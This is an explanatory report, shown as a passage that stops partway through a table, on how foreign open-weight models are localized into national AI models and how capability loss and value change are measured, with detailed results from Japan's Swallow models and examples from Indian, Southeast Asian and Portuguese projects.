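# Does capability loss from localization limit how far national AI models are re-aligned?

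## What is done to a foreign model to localize it, and what might that limit?

Localization is the further training of an existing AI language model so that it copes better with the language, knowledge or norms of one country or region. The starting point, the base model, is usually a foreign open-weight model. Its developer has published the weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned, and anyone may download them and carry on training. (Engineers also use "base model" more narrowly, for a model that has not yet had any training as an assistant. "Pretrained only" is the clearer name for that.)

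*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, including data centres. Most of the model projects that disclose a base fine-tune a foreign open-weight model. Three-fifths of those bases are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. About 40% of all model projects start from scratch instead.

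### Why adapt a foreign model

Developers adapt foreign models mostly because they lack the computing power and text to build their own. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Japan's Swallow models, cites an estimate of about nine English web pages for every Japanese one. The Swallow models, made by training Llama 2 further on Japanese, scored 8.4 to 17.4 points higher on average across Japanese tests than Japanese models of similar size built from scratch. That comparison dates from late 2023, but according to CNAS, all of the from-scratch models in its index still lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion in the Chinese model Kimi K3.

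Governments want such models for different reasons. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, lists personal data protection in Europe, local industry in the Middle East and much of Asia, and fear in smaller economies that a foreign supplier will cut them off. A downloaded model addresses that last fear fairly well, since nobody can withdraw the copy. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national model. The reason given in a Ukrainian statement in a Tony Blair Institute report is that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer".

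Another worry remains after a developer downloads a foreign model. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) describes the fear that values embedded in the training data of foreign models will spread at scale, and gives the example of ChatGPT writing "Sea of Japan" where Seoul prefers "East Sea". A developer who adapts a foreign model gets its skills cheaply, but also gets whatever judgments its weights carry.

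### The stages, in order

Developers make a language model in two broad steps. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. A thorough localization project repeats both steps on a smaller scale, sometimes after changing the model's vocabulary.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole sequence in unusual detail. Their company, Gnani.AI, built Evon, a model for English and eight Indian languages, from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 30 billion weights. The GPU-hours below leave out failed runs and side experiments. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

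| Stage of Evon's training | Data | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up of new vocabulary | about 3 billion tokens | 139 |
| Continued pretraining | 1.269 trillion tokens | about 35,100 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 15.2 million examples in the final set | about 17,200 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40 steps of 128 prompts | 763 |

**Vocabulary.** A model reads text as tokens from a fixed list, and a list made mainly for English splits text in other scripts into fragments. In Llama 2, the single Japanese character for "cat" becomes three tokens, none of which means anything by itself. Fujii and colleagues added 11,176 Japanese entries to the list, which cut the number of tokens in their Japanese text by 56.2%. Raj and colleagues added 32,000 entries, which reduced the average Indian-language word from 3.55 tokens to 2.18. These additions mostly improve efficiency, because more text fits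 into the same training budget and context window.

Adding entries to a model's vocabulary can itself reduce its capability. Each new entry needs its own rows of weights and competes with the old entries whenever the model picks its next token. On HellaSwag, an English test of commonsense sentence completion, Evon's score dropped from 79.0% to 71.5% after the team added the new rows. Even with the rest of the model frozen, a warm-up on Indian text alone left the score at 50.0%. A warm-up with 10% English in the mix brought it back to 79.0%.

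Some projects keep the original model's vocabulary. AI Singapore did so with its Southeast Asian models, also built on Nemotron, because adding entries would have meant changing weights that already worked. But *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that for Khmer, Lao and Tamil, the original tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as the one in the previous SEA-LION. The team suspects that such languages gain less from the same amount of training.

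**Continued pretraining** gives the existing model more next-word training on a large new body of text. It is normally the largest stage, though the amount of text varies widely. AI Singapore used 150 billion tokens for its smaller model and 33.5 billion for its larger one. The first Swallow models were trained on about 100 billion, and the 2026 generation on 200 or 400 billion, depending on the base model. Evon's 1.269 trillion is at the high end.

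The text used for continued pretraining is seldom all local. Developers mix in English, mathematics and code to preserve the model's existing skills, a practice known as replay, and newer projects also add worked examples of reasoning. This stage mainly adds local knowledge and fluency. Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) compares one model after each stage of training, and the model's scores for knowledge about Japan and for translation hardly changed in the stages after continued pretraining.

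The effects of localization depend partly on whether the base model has already been post-trained. Swallow LLM's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) explains that the team had to run continued pretraining on the post-trained GPT-OSS because OpenAI never released a pretrained-only version of the open-weight model. According to slides from AIST, the Japanese research institute that co-develops Swallow, doing this naively turns a reasoning model back into a non-reasoning one, with a large drop in performance.

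Developers then use **supervised fine-tuning**, which trains the model to produce good responses to example requests. The model learns to behave as an assistant, which means following requests, calling tools, holding a conversation, and answering in the language and script the user wants. Evon's final set held about 15.2 million examples, 64% of them in English. In the Swallow comparison, the gains at this stage were mainly in science and mathematics, which much of the fine-tuning data covered.

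Fine-tuning also sets a model's opinions, whether or not anybody intends it to. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained-only models on two popular general-purpose datasets and tracked their positions on contested topics. Neither dataset was about immigration, but one raised a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on the subject by 0.38, with most of the rise very early in training. The other barely changed that probability, and the model drifted towards supporting immigration.

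**Preference tuning** trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, to make the better one more likely. In a simple example from *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU* (2025), the preferred response is in clean Traditional Chinese, and the rejected one is an earlier output from the model itself that mixes languages or distorts the meaning.

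Preference training takes comparatively little compute. For AMALIA, a model for European Portuguese, it used 478,000 pairs and took 12 hours on 64 processors, compared with 76 hours on the same number for supervised fine-tuning. Even so, according to the *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), a first attempt with 200,000 prompts improved the model overall but weakened its mathematics and instruction following, so the team added preference data aimed at those two skills.

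Developers can try to instil a country's norms through preference tuning by marking the locally proper answer as the better one. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference tuning with standard datasets rarely changes the values set by fine-tuning, because the two responses in a pair usually express similar values. Pairs built to differ in values did shift them. Several current projects have no separate preference-tuning stage. The released Evon and the 2026 Swallow models went straight from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

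In **reinforcement learning**, the last stage, the model generates attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training favours those that scored well. Evon produced 16 attempts per prompt on mathematics, multiple-choice questions, structured output and office tasks with tools. This stage mainly affects hard reasoning. The Swallow model's gains were in graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming, although all of its reinforcement learning used mathematics problems.

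A model can quickly lose behaviour that training does not reward. None of Evon's rewards depended on the language of the answer, and after 40 steps the share of Indian-language reading questions that it answered in English had risen from 8.7% to 91.7%. AI Singapore used a different method. Its model wrote responses across more than 100,000 sessions, and a much larger NVIDIA model supplied its own preferences token by token, so a second foreign model also influenced the result.

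Continued pretraining took about two-thirds of Evon's recorded GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning, the final stage, took less than 2%. Yet reinforcement learning switched the language of most answers on that reading test, so the hours spent on a stage are a poor guide to how much users will notice its effect.

### Forgetting

Training a base model on new material changes the same weights that store what it learned earlier, so the model can lose abilities it once had. Researchers call this loss forgetting, or "catastrophic" forgetting when it is severe. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies forgetting as the main risk of continued pretraining.

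The smallest of the first Swallow models was made by training the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 further on mostly Japanese text. Its score on TriviaQA, an English general-knowledge quiz, fell from 62.7% to 48.4%, even though one-tenth of the training text was English, included to prevent forgetting. On a comparable Japanese quiz, its score rose from 34.1 to 59.7.

### Changing values, shallowly or deeply

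Value re-alignment is training meant to change which moral, social or political judgments a model makes when the user has not asked for a particular viewpoint. It differs from teaching facts. Bhatia and colleagues distinguish asking what the current immigration rate is, which has a factual answer, from asking whether to stop immigration, which calls for a judgment. They define a model's value on a topic as the average probabilities, over many questions and responses, that a response supports a position, stays neutral, or opposes it. The size of a value change is the difference in those probabilities before and after training.

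In an invented example, a user writes, "My father can no longer live alone. I can afford a good care home, but he wants to move in with me. Must I take him?" The base model replies that this is a personal choice and that the user's own wellbeing counts as much as the father's. The ministry for family affairs in the user's country disputes no fact here, but it holds that children owe their parents a home and that care homes are for people with no children able to help. On the topic of duty to parents, the base model might be 20% supportive, 70% neutral and 10% opposed, while the ministry would like 90% support.

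Suppose the developers fine-tune the model on a few thousand approved answers about ageing parents, and it now gives the ministry's reply. The change is shallow if it stops at familiar cases like these, and deep if the new judgment also holds in new topics, languages and tasks. A deeply changed model would give the same reply in English, take the father into account when a user wants help comparing two jobs, one of them in a distant city, and still treat the duty as binding when it marks school essays on family life. Depth refers only to how widely the new judgment applies. If it also included how much training the change takes, the claim set out below would be partly true by definition.

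Real models fall somewhere between the two. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on reworded versions of some American opinion-survey questions and held out others. The models' answers moved towards the opinions in the training data on both sets, but less on the held-out questions. Those questions were still multiple-choice survey items, so the study did not test whether the change carries over to new languages or new kinds of task.

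### The claim in four links

Put together, forgetting and value change suggest an argument about national models. It runs as follows.

1. Heavy training on local material costs a model some of its general ability.
2. Deep value change needs training that heavy.
3. Developers hold back from deep value change because they fear that cost.
4. Base-model defaults, the judgments a localized model makes because its base model made them, therefore survive.

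Each of these links can fail independently. The first would fail if a good mixture of training text kept the capability loss close to zero. The second would fail if a modest set of well-chosen examples could teach the model to apply the ministry's view of family duty to new topics and in new languages, since the developers could then change the model deeply without heavy training.

The third link is about developers' motives. They may leave a model's values almost unchanged because nobody asked them for more, because they lack the data, or because they are content with the foreign model's defaults. In that case, fear of losing ability in mathematics and English would not explain their choice, even if the fear were well founded.

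As for the fourth link, the base model's defaults could survive for reasons unrelated to the first three. They could also disappear without anyone trying to remove them, if training on hundreds of billions of tokens of local text shifted the model's judgments along with its vocabulary and knowledge. And if a different foreign model wrote the fine-tuning examples, the judgments users see may come from that model instead of the base model.

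## How can one tell what a localized model has lost?

The first link in the argument, that heavy local training reduces a model's general ability, is the easiest of the four to test. Testers can use the same method as programmers, who rerun old tests after changing a piece of software to see whether anything that used to work has broken. This is called regression testing. For a language model, a tester gives the base and localized models the same questions in English, mathematics and coding, under the same settings, and subtracts the base model's score from the localized model's. A negative result may mean forgetting, but a score can also fall while the underlying skill is intact.

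Even when two models are tested under the same settings, the result can depend on which settings are used. *MILU* (2024), an Indian benchmark, compared several Indian-language models with the foreign model Llama 2 7B. The Hindi model OpenHathi scored 0.28% below Llama when the prompt contained no worked examples and 0.58% above it when the prompt contained five. A test using only one of these prompts would have shown either a small loss or a small gain.

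### What the national leaderboards test

The Swallow Project, the Japanese team that also publishes as Swallow LLM, runs the leaderboard best suited to measuring what a localized model has lost, because it scores Japanese and English separately. It tests pretrained-only models on ten tasks in each language. The English tasks cover trivia, common sense, reading, exam questions in dozens of subjects, school and competition mathematics, and writing short programs that must pass automatic checks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and one point means a difference of 0.01.

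Some tasks, including the exam questions and the programming test, exist in both languages, which helps to separate a skill from the language it is tested in. A model that has become worse at programming should do worse on both versions of the programming test, while a model that has only lost some English should do worse mainly on the English one. Individual task scores also matter because a model can lose a skill while its average rises. In the Swallow Project's *Llama 3.3 Swallow* (2025), the Japanese average rose by 2.8 points even though the score for programming from Japanese instructions fell by 14.0.

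The team launched a second version in August 2025 for post-trained models, especially reasoning models. Since a revision in May 2026, it has had eight Japanese tasks and seven English ones, including graduate-level science questions (GPQA), an American olympiad qualifying exam (AIME) and programming contests. Averages from different versions cannot be compared directly. The choice of tasks also affects rankings. The Swallow Project's *Swallow LLM Leaderboard v2* attributes the modest ranking of the team's own models at the launch partly to the fact that only two of the new tasks tested knowledge, which had been the focus of their training.

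The main test suite for Southeast Asia is AI Singapore's *SEA-HELM*. Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025) describe its five groups of tests: grammar; culture; safety; instruction following and conversation; and classic language tasks such as translation and question answering. The suite began with Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and AI Singapore has since added Malay and Burmese. Native speakers help build the datasets, and the prompts are in the language being tested.

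SEA-HELM also uses a different scale from Swallow. It corrects each score for guessing and rescales it from 0 to 100. On a four-choice test, where guessing gets 25% right, the usual correction turns 40% correct into (40 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 20 points. A drop of 3 percentage points in raw accuracy then becomes a drop of 4 points.

The overall SEA-HELM score averages results for Southeast Asian languages only, and English appears only as one side of the translation tasks. AI Singapore uses this suite to compare its newest models with NVIDIA's, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* contains no separate English results. The model card for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* also lists no general English, mathematics or coding benchmarks. These comparisons measure a model's gains in the region's languages, so any loss in English remains unknown.

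Indian suites have much the same gap. MILU has more than 80,000 multiple-choice questions in 11 languages and emphasizes culturally relevant topics, according to *ParamBench* (2025). Its developers tested 45 models, but their comparison of Indian models with Llama covers only Hindi, Kannada and Telugu. *BhashaBench V1* (2025) is bilingual, but it tests India-specific knowledge, so it would be a poor way to detect a loss of general mathematics. Some of this is deliberate. AI4Bharat's *Indic LLM-Arena*, a leaderboard on which the public votes, is based on the view that perfect English is irrelevant if a model fails to understand a farmer in rural Maharashtra. That is a sensible way to choose a model for the farmer, but it does not show a developer whether localization has made the model worse at arithmetic.

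None of these suites and leaderboards measures a change in values. The closest is KALAHI, the Filipino culture test in SEA-HELM. It has 150 prompts that native speakers helped to write. Each describes a situation that a Filipino might face, and the model has to pick a culturally appropriate response. In a newer variant, the model writes its own response, which another model grades. But a model can pass if it has learned Filipino customs, even if it doesn't follow them by default when nobody has mentioned the Philippines. The safety tests mostly measure whether a model can detect toxic or inappropriate text.

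The invented ministry's model could therefore shift from neutrality to firm support for duty to parents without changing any of these scores. Opinion surveys come closer to measuring this shift. Susanto and colleagues chose not to rely on them for their culture tests, partly because outsiders often choose the questions.

### Dividing a loss between two stages

Even with English scores in hand, a tester still has to decide which two models to subtract. Google's small model Gemma 2 2B makes a good worked example, because four related scores are available. The Swallow team took the pretrained-only version, gave it continued pretraining with a focus on Japanese, and then post-trained the result into an assistant. Google had made an assistant of its own from the same starting point. The Swallow Project's *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* (2025) gives these English averages:

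| Model | English average |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, pretrained only | 0.439 |
| The same model after Swallow's continued pretraining | 0.426 |
| Swallow's finished assistant | 0.431 |
| Google's finished assistant | 0.489 |

Swallow's assistant scores 5.8 points lower in English than Google's (0.431 against 0.489). Forgetting during continued pretraining explains only 1.3 of those points, the drop from 0.439 for Google's starting model to 0.426 for Swallow's. The other 4.5 points come from post-training, which added 5.0 points to Google's model but only 0.5 to Swallow's.

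Swallow's post-training data contained no English, and the team suspects that this is why the English score barely rose. If that is right, more than three-quarters of the 5.8-point gap is improvement the localized model never gained, and less than a quarter is ability that Japanese training erased. The developer of a national model would have some reason to do less local-language training if it had erased all 5.8 points, but if most of the gap comes from missing English examples, the obvious remedy is to add some.

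This division is only arithmetic, and an experiment could contradict it. It assumes that Google's post-training would also have added 5.0 points to the Swallow version. The two recipes also differed in more than language, since Swallow's assistant learned by imitating the responses of a larger Gemma model. Still, the pattern is the same in the 9-billion-weight version, where continued pretraining accounts for 0.2 points of a 3.8-point gap in English.

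A tester with fewer of these scores could have reached quite different answers. Comparing Swallow's finished assistant with the original pretrained-only model gives a loss of 0.8 points, because the small gain from post-training offsets part of the earlier drop. Comparing Swallow's model before post-training with Google's finished assistant gives a loss of 6.3 points, most of which is the benefit Google's model got from being trained as an assistant.

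The second mistake is easy to make when a vendor's assistant is better known than the pretrained-only model behind it. Comparing two finished assistants can also mislead. Swallow's 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model started from Alibaba's pretrained-only version, so the score gap between it and Alibaba's own assistant reflects the quality of two training recipes, as Swallow LLM points out. The 32-billion-weight model started from Alibaba's finished assistant, because no pretrained-only version was available, so subtracting one score from the other does compare the same model before and after localization.

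The choice of baseline can also change the size of a gain. AI Singapore's smaller Nemotron-based model scores 51.57 on SEA-HELM, while NVIDIA's two assistants of that size score 46.89 and 46.06. The gain is therefore 4.7 or 5.5 points overall, and 10.6 or 15.9 points for Tamil alone, depending on which NVIDIA model is the baseline.

### When the test is at fault

The Swallow team's original method suited pretrained-only models. For most tasks, testers put a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot testing), and the model had to answer immediately. A pretrained-only model may not understand the task without such examples. A reasoning model does badly when it has to answer immediately, because it was trained to write a long reasoning trace first.

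In the team's tests, the old method underrated a small Llama model, which had learned to reason from the outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, by as much as 30 points on hard mathematics and science. In March 2025 the Swallow Project decided not to publish its results for models of this kind. The second version of the leaderboard drops the examples by default, presents each question in the model's own chat format, leaves room for reasoning, and grades only the final answer.

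A regression test is most likely to mislead when localization changes the type of model. For example, if a developer turns an ordinary assistant into a reasoning model, its mathematics score could collapse under the old test rules even though its mathematics has improved.

Bad formatting can also lower a model's test score and be mistaken for lost skill. ELYZA-Thinking-1.0-Qwen-32B, a Japanese reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, scored low on the Japanese programming test, which did not match its developer's published results. Swallow LLM investigated and found that the model sometimes put text directly after the marks that close a block of code, and sometimes closed its reasoning trace more than once. The grading program could not process either error, so the score may understate how well the model programs. These errors also cause problems for anyone who feeds the output into other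 software, but a little fine-tuning on format might well fix them, and they are not evidence that Japanese training erased programming knowledge.

SEA-HELM deliberately has strict rules of this sort. The model must put a set word, such as the Indonesian for "answer", before its answer, and a response without it counts as no answer. On the instruction-following test, the suite multiplies accuracy by the share of responses in the right language, so a model that follows 80% of its instructions but uses the right language only half the time gets 40%. Evon, the Indian model that came to answer most local-language reading questions in English, would score very badly on such a test even if it understood every question. Anyone who finds a sudden drop should read some of the model's answers before calling it forgetting.

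Dialogue tests have a further weakness, since another language model usually does the grading. The Swallow team instructed its judge, GPT-4o, to penalize answers that were not in Japanese, but it still gave some English answers high marks. When the team counted characters, Japanese made up about 62% of the text from GPT models and about 72% of the text from its own. Changing the judge also changes the scores, so a before-and-after comparison is safe only if the same judge graded both models. The Swallow Project's *About evaluation* reports lower dialogue scores than other leaderboards and attributes this to a different version of GPT-4, although the ranking of models stayed mostly the same.

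Many models now score close to the top of the dialogue test. Swallow's two larger Qwen3 models got 0.889 and 0.894 on the Japanese version, which the team considers near the limit of what the test can measure. In August 2025, the much smaller gpt-oss-20b scored above GPT-5. When two models both score near the top, equal scores are weak evidence that nothing has been lost. For this reason, the team replaced one of its Japanese mathematics tests with harder problems in 2026.

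### Sampling error

Some differences are due only to the choice of questions. If a model would answer a share *p* of all questions of a certain kind correctly, its score on a test with *n* of them has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of the time, the score will lie within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The two years of AIME on the Swallow leaderboard contain 60 questions, and GPQA in its most common form has 198. For a model that gets about 70% right, the formula gives these figures, in points:

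| Questions | Standard error | 95% margin for one score | 95% margin for a difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.9 | ±11.6 | ±16.4 |
| 198 | 3.3 | ±6.4 | ±9.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | ±2.8 | ±4.0 |

On the 60-question test, a localized model could score ten points below its base model without having lost any capability. The table includes a row for 1,000 questions because AI Singapore uses between 100 and 1,000 items from each SEA-HELM dataset.

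The last column overstates the uncertainty in a proper regression test because it treats the two scores as independent. Both models answer the same questions, so the luck of getting an easy or a hard set partly cancels out, and the margin of error depends on how often only one model solves a question. Suppose that on the 198-question test the base model alone solves 20 questions and the localized model alone solves 10. The drop is 10 questions, or 5.1 points. Its standard error is √(20 + 10 − 10²/198) ÷ 198, or about 2.7 points, so the 95% margin is ±5.4 points and the drop is not quite distinguishable from zero. A tester needs the results for every question to calculate this margin, and leaderboards that show only averages do not provide them.

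Repeating a test averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. In May 2026 the Swallow Project began to run GPQA and AIME four times per model because both tests are short. If a model always solves 42 of a test's 60 questions and never solves the rest, four runs are no more informative than one. The original SEA-HELM used single runs and had no error bars. AI Singapore now runs each model eight times and also randomly redraws the set of prompts 2,000 times to measure how much the score depends on them.

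Averages over many tasks are steadier, particularly when some tasks have thousands of questions, as several of Swallow's English tasks do. Gemma 2 2B's 1.3-point drop during continued pretraining may therefore be a real but small loss. Gemma 2 9B's 0.2-point drop is too small to distinguish from no loss.

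## What did Japan's Swallow models lose and gain?

Since December 2023, the Swallow team at the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST has localized a series of foreign models and published its recipes and scores. It started with Llama 2, moved on to Mistral, Gemma 2 and newer versions of Llama, and in 2026 turned to Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The Swallow Project's *Open Japanese LLMs from academic research and development* describes the aim as models that know a great deal about Japan and also excel in English, mathematics, coding and reasoning, and by that standard a loss in any of those areas is a defect.

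### 2023: a loss on every English test

For the first recipe, Fujii and colleagues trained three sizes of Llama 2 on about 100 billion further tokens. Of these, 90% were Japanese, and the rest were split evenly between English web pages and English scientific papers. In the table, the Japanese average covers eight tests and the English average covers six. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems.

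| Weights | Japanese average | English average | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32.0 → 39.4 | 49.0 → 44.0 | 62.7 → 48.4 | 14.1 → 11.3 |
| 13 billion | 39.6 → 46.3 | 54.0 → 49.2 | 72.6 → 58.5 | 24.0 → 20.4 |
| 70 billion | 48.3 → 55.3 | 62.7 → 60.4 | 82.4 → 77.6 | 52.8 → 48.7 |

These figures are out of date, since the team has long since replaced both the base model and the training recipe. All six English scores fell at all three model sizes, though sometimes by less than a point. TriviaQA, which requires a model to answer from memory, accounted for about half of the fall in the average for the two smaller models. Scores on the English reading test, which supplies the passage, fell by 2.7 points at most.

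The average loss fell from 5.0 points in the smallest model to 2.3 in the largest. Almost all of that improvement came between 13 and 70 billion weights, but the team also halved the peak learning rate for the largest model. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. A lower rate might have preserved some of the smaller models' English too, so these three models are weak evidence that size alone reduces the loss. On GSM8K, an arithmetic test, the loss grew with size from 2.8 points to 4.1, although it shrank from 20% to 8% of the original score.

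In arithmetic, the English losses came with larger gains in Japanese. On Japanese translations of GSM8K problems, the largest model rose from 35.6 to 48.4, while its English score fell from 52.8 to 48.7, leaving it about equally good in both languages. The smaller models' scores also converged, so the loss was not in arithmetic itself. Fujii and colleagues concluded that English reasoning ability had not fully carried over into Japanese. Translation into Japanese improved by 15 to 41% relative to the original scores, while translation into English worsened by 4 to 13%.

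Stopping training earlier might have preserved some of the models' English ability, but it would have left their Japanese weaker. The team tested the models after roughly every 20 billion tokens, and the average Japanese score was still rising at 100 billion.

### 2024: protecting English

The team soon had a practical reason to preserve the models' English skills. The Swallow Project's *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024) explains that arithmetic, general knowledge and programming transfer well from English to Japanese. A developer who lets those skills weaken in English therefore risks losing them for Japanese users too.

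By then the team was using a larger set of English tests, on which the smallest Llama 2-based model had lost 6.1 points and the largest 2.7. The next table shows how continued pretraining changed later models' average scores, in points. The Swallow Project reported the Gemma figures in 2025, after adding a tenth English test.

| Model | Released | Japanese average | English average |
|---|---|---|---|
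| Llama 3 Swallow 70B | mid-2024 | +2.5 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B | late 2024 | +5.5 to +6.3 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B | October 2024 | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| Gemma-2-Llama Swallow 9B | May 2025 | +5.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-Llama Swallow 27B | May 2025 | +4.8 | +1.0 |

(Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B has a range because an update a month after its release improved its Japanese.)

For the Llama 3.1 models, the team chose its English and code data more carefully. It picked a web dataset that had helped with general knowledge and a code collection that had helped with programming, then ran trials on the 8-billion-weight model to find a good balance between Japanese and English. The larger model, trained on a mixture chosen this way, improved in English. The team suggests that large models may be less prone to forgetting.

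The 1.5-point rise deserves some caution because Llama 3.1 70B started 1.6 points below Llama 3 70B on the same English tests, so it had more room to improve. The localized version only reached about the level Llama 3 70B had before any Japanese training.

Maintaining English may also have limited the model's gains in Japanese. Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B got the same Japanese average as its predecessor, 0.593, despite a larger and better-filtered Japanese corpus. The team had expected a higher score and suspects that its effort to maintain English was the reason. If so, there was still a trade-off between the two languages, but a comparison of English scores before and after training can't detect Japanese ability that the model never gained.

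The Gemma 2 models are better evidence on the effect of size than the Llama 2 models, because the change in their English average improves steadily with size, starting from a 1.3-point loss for the 2-billion-parameter version. The differences between sizes are small, but for a developer who can afford a medium-sized model, the effect on the English average is little reason not to add Japanese.

### Programming was harder to keep

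Programming ability fell sharply, which the averages don't show. The clearest evidence comes from the Swallow Project's trial runs before it built Llama 3.3 Swallow. The team trained copies of Llama 3 8B on 50 billion tokens of only Japanese text, and varied only the kind of text. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and all three tests are in Japanese.

| Training text | Quiz on Japan | Arithmetic | Programming |
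|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 40.0 | 33.2 | 33.1 |
| General web pages | 56.3 | 32.8 | 23.9 |
| The most educational web pages | 59.9 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| Questions and answers written from those pages | 63.5 | 40.4 | 27.6 |
| Both educational pages and questions | 65.3 | 41.6 | 25.4 |

In every run, knowledge of Japan rose and programming scores fell by 5.5 to 9.2 points. Three similar runs from 2024 ended with programming scores about the same or even lower, at 22.3 to 24.1. All seven runs share one baseline score, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent results, but the drop is large and appears in every run.

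Arithmetic scores, by contrast, barely changed with ordinary web pages, and they rose by 7 or 8 points when the text included questions and answers written by a Gemma model. In the 2024 runs, however, a filter that favoured encyclopedia-like pages lowered the arithmetic score from 34.4 to about 28, and the team countered this by adding a dataset that included mathematics. Training on Japanese text alone evidently damages some technical skills more than others, depending on what the text contains, and Japanese web pages presumably contain little code.

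The finished model, Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B, was released in March 2025. Its training mixture included code, but its score for programming from Japanese instructions still fell by 14.0 points. Arithmetic fell by 0.8 points. The model improved on the other eight of the ten Japanese tests, which raised its average by 2.8 points. Its score on the Japan quiz rose from 0.570 to 0.732, and its summarization score rose from 0.179 to 0.283.

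With the first version of the code data, that fall had been more than 20 points. The data came from The Stack v2, a public code collection. The team kept only the Python files and removed any with syntax errors or low scores from an automatic style checker. When that proved insufficient, it had Llama 3.3 itself rewrite the programs to follow Google's style guide and good coding practice. In trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, training on the rewritten code raised programming scores by 5 points in Japanese and 9 in English.

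Including some code was therefore not enough to preserve programming skill, probably because the base model already wrote better code than the typical file in the collection contained, so learning to predict such files made it worse. Part of the loss may also have occurred because Meta had already post-trained Llama 3.3 into an assistant, and next-word training can undo some of what post-training adds.

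The team later recovered about two-thirds of the loss by turning the rewritten code into a million pairs of requests and answers for fine-tuning, which raised the score from 0.604 to 0.700. In experiments on the smaller model, programming examples had less effect when the team mixed them with Japanese conversation from the start, so it trained on programming alone first and added conversation in a second round.

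Base models also became stronger over these years, so it is hard to credit the training recipe for every improvement. A June 2025 update avoids this problem because the team retrained Llama 3.1 8B, the same base model it had localized in 2024, with newer data. The Swallow Project's *Llama 3.1 Swallow v0.5* (2025) reports that the new version beat the old one by 15.5 points in programming and 10.8 in arithmetic, both in Japanese. Slides from the Swallow Project give gains in English of 19.1 points for programming, 17.8 for arithmetic and 16.2 for competition mathematics.

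The foreign model was the same both times, so these differences must come from what the team did to it. It is less clear which part of the newer training caused them, because it combined rewritten code, rewritten mathematics and synthetic Japanese questions. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), a comparison from outside the project, also found that the new version's assistant scored higher than its base model on the Japanese portions of tests that do not depend on knowledge of any one language. It adds that adapting an already strong model takes a carefully designed training strategy.

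### 2026: reasoning models

In February 2026 the team released five reasoning models, three built on Qwen3 and two on GPT-OSS. They were still the newest Swallow models on the project's leaderboard after its May 2026 update.

Okazaki, the project's leader, breaks down the training text in *継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築*, a set of slides on building reasoning models through continued pretraining. The text is 45% Japanese web pages, 20% English web pages, and 20% mathematics and code. The remaining 15% consists of requests with a full reasoning trace and an answer, written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

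The Japanese share of the training data is half what it was in 2023, but the total amount of data has grown. GPT-OSS Swallow had 419.4 billion tokens of continued pretraining, and the Swallow Project's *Qwen3 Swallow 32B RL v0.2* (2026) gives 209.7 billion for the Qwen3 models. Japanese web text makes up 45% of this, or about 189 billion tokens for each GPT-OSS model and 94 billion for each Qwen3 model. The first Swallow models each had about 90 billion tokens of Japanese. The team reduced the loss without localizing less, by keeping at least as much Japanese and adding far more English, mathematics, code and reasoning data.

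When the team left the reasoning examples out of continued pretraining and introduced them only during fine-tuning, on 10 to 40% of AIME problems the models repeated the same thought endlessly and never reached an answer. Including the examples in continued pretraining made reasoning more stable, and it stayed stable after fine-tuning.

Okazaki also describes a fine-tuning experiment in which Japanese data damaged a model's performance in Japanese. The table shows percentages of correct answers.

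| Fine-tuning data | Mathematics in Japanese | Programming in Japanese | AIME, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 70.7 | 15.0 |
| English science, mathematics and code, with reasoning | 85.9 | 80.1 | 37.9 |
| The same, plus Japanese conversation without reasoning | 68.6 | 69.3 | 52.5 |

Training on English examples alone improved the Japanese scores. Adding Japanese conversations with the reasoning removed pushed Japanese mathematics below its starting level, while English competition mathematics (AIME) kept improving. Okazaki attributes the drop to the model learning not to reason when the question was in Japanese. The AIME score shows that the model still had the skill, but Japanese users no longer benefited from it. The team never released its first attempt at Qwen3 Swallow, partly because that model also failed to reason deeply when prompted in Japanese.

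The next table compares three of the released models with their starting points and the other two with Alibaba's assistants. JamC-QA, a multiple-choice test, measures the gains in knowledge of Japan.

| Swallow model | Compared with | Knowledge of Japan | English average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | its starting point | +13.0 | 0.788, higher |
| GPT-OSS 120B | its starting point | +11.4 | 0.804, higher |
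| Qwen3 32B | its starting point | +3.9 | 0.792, higher |
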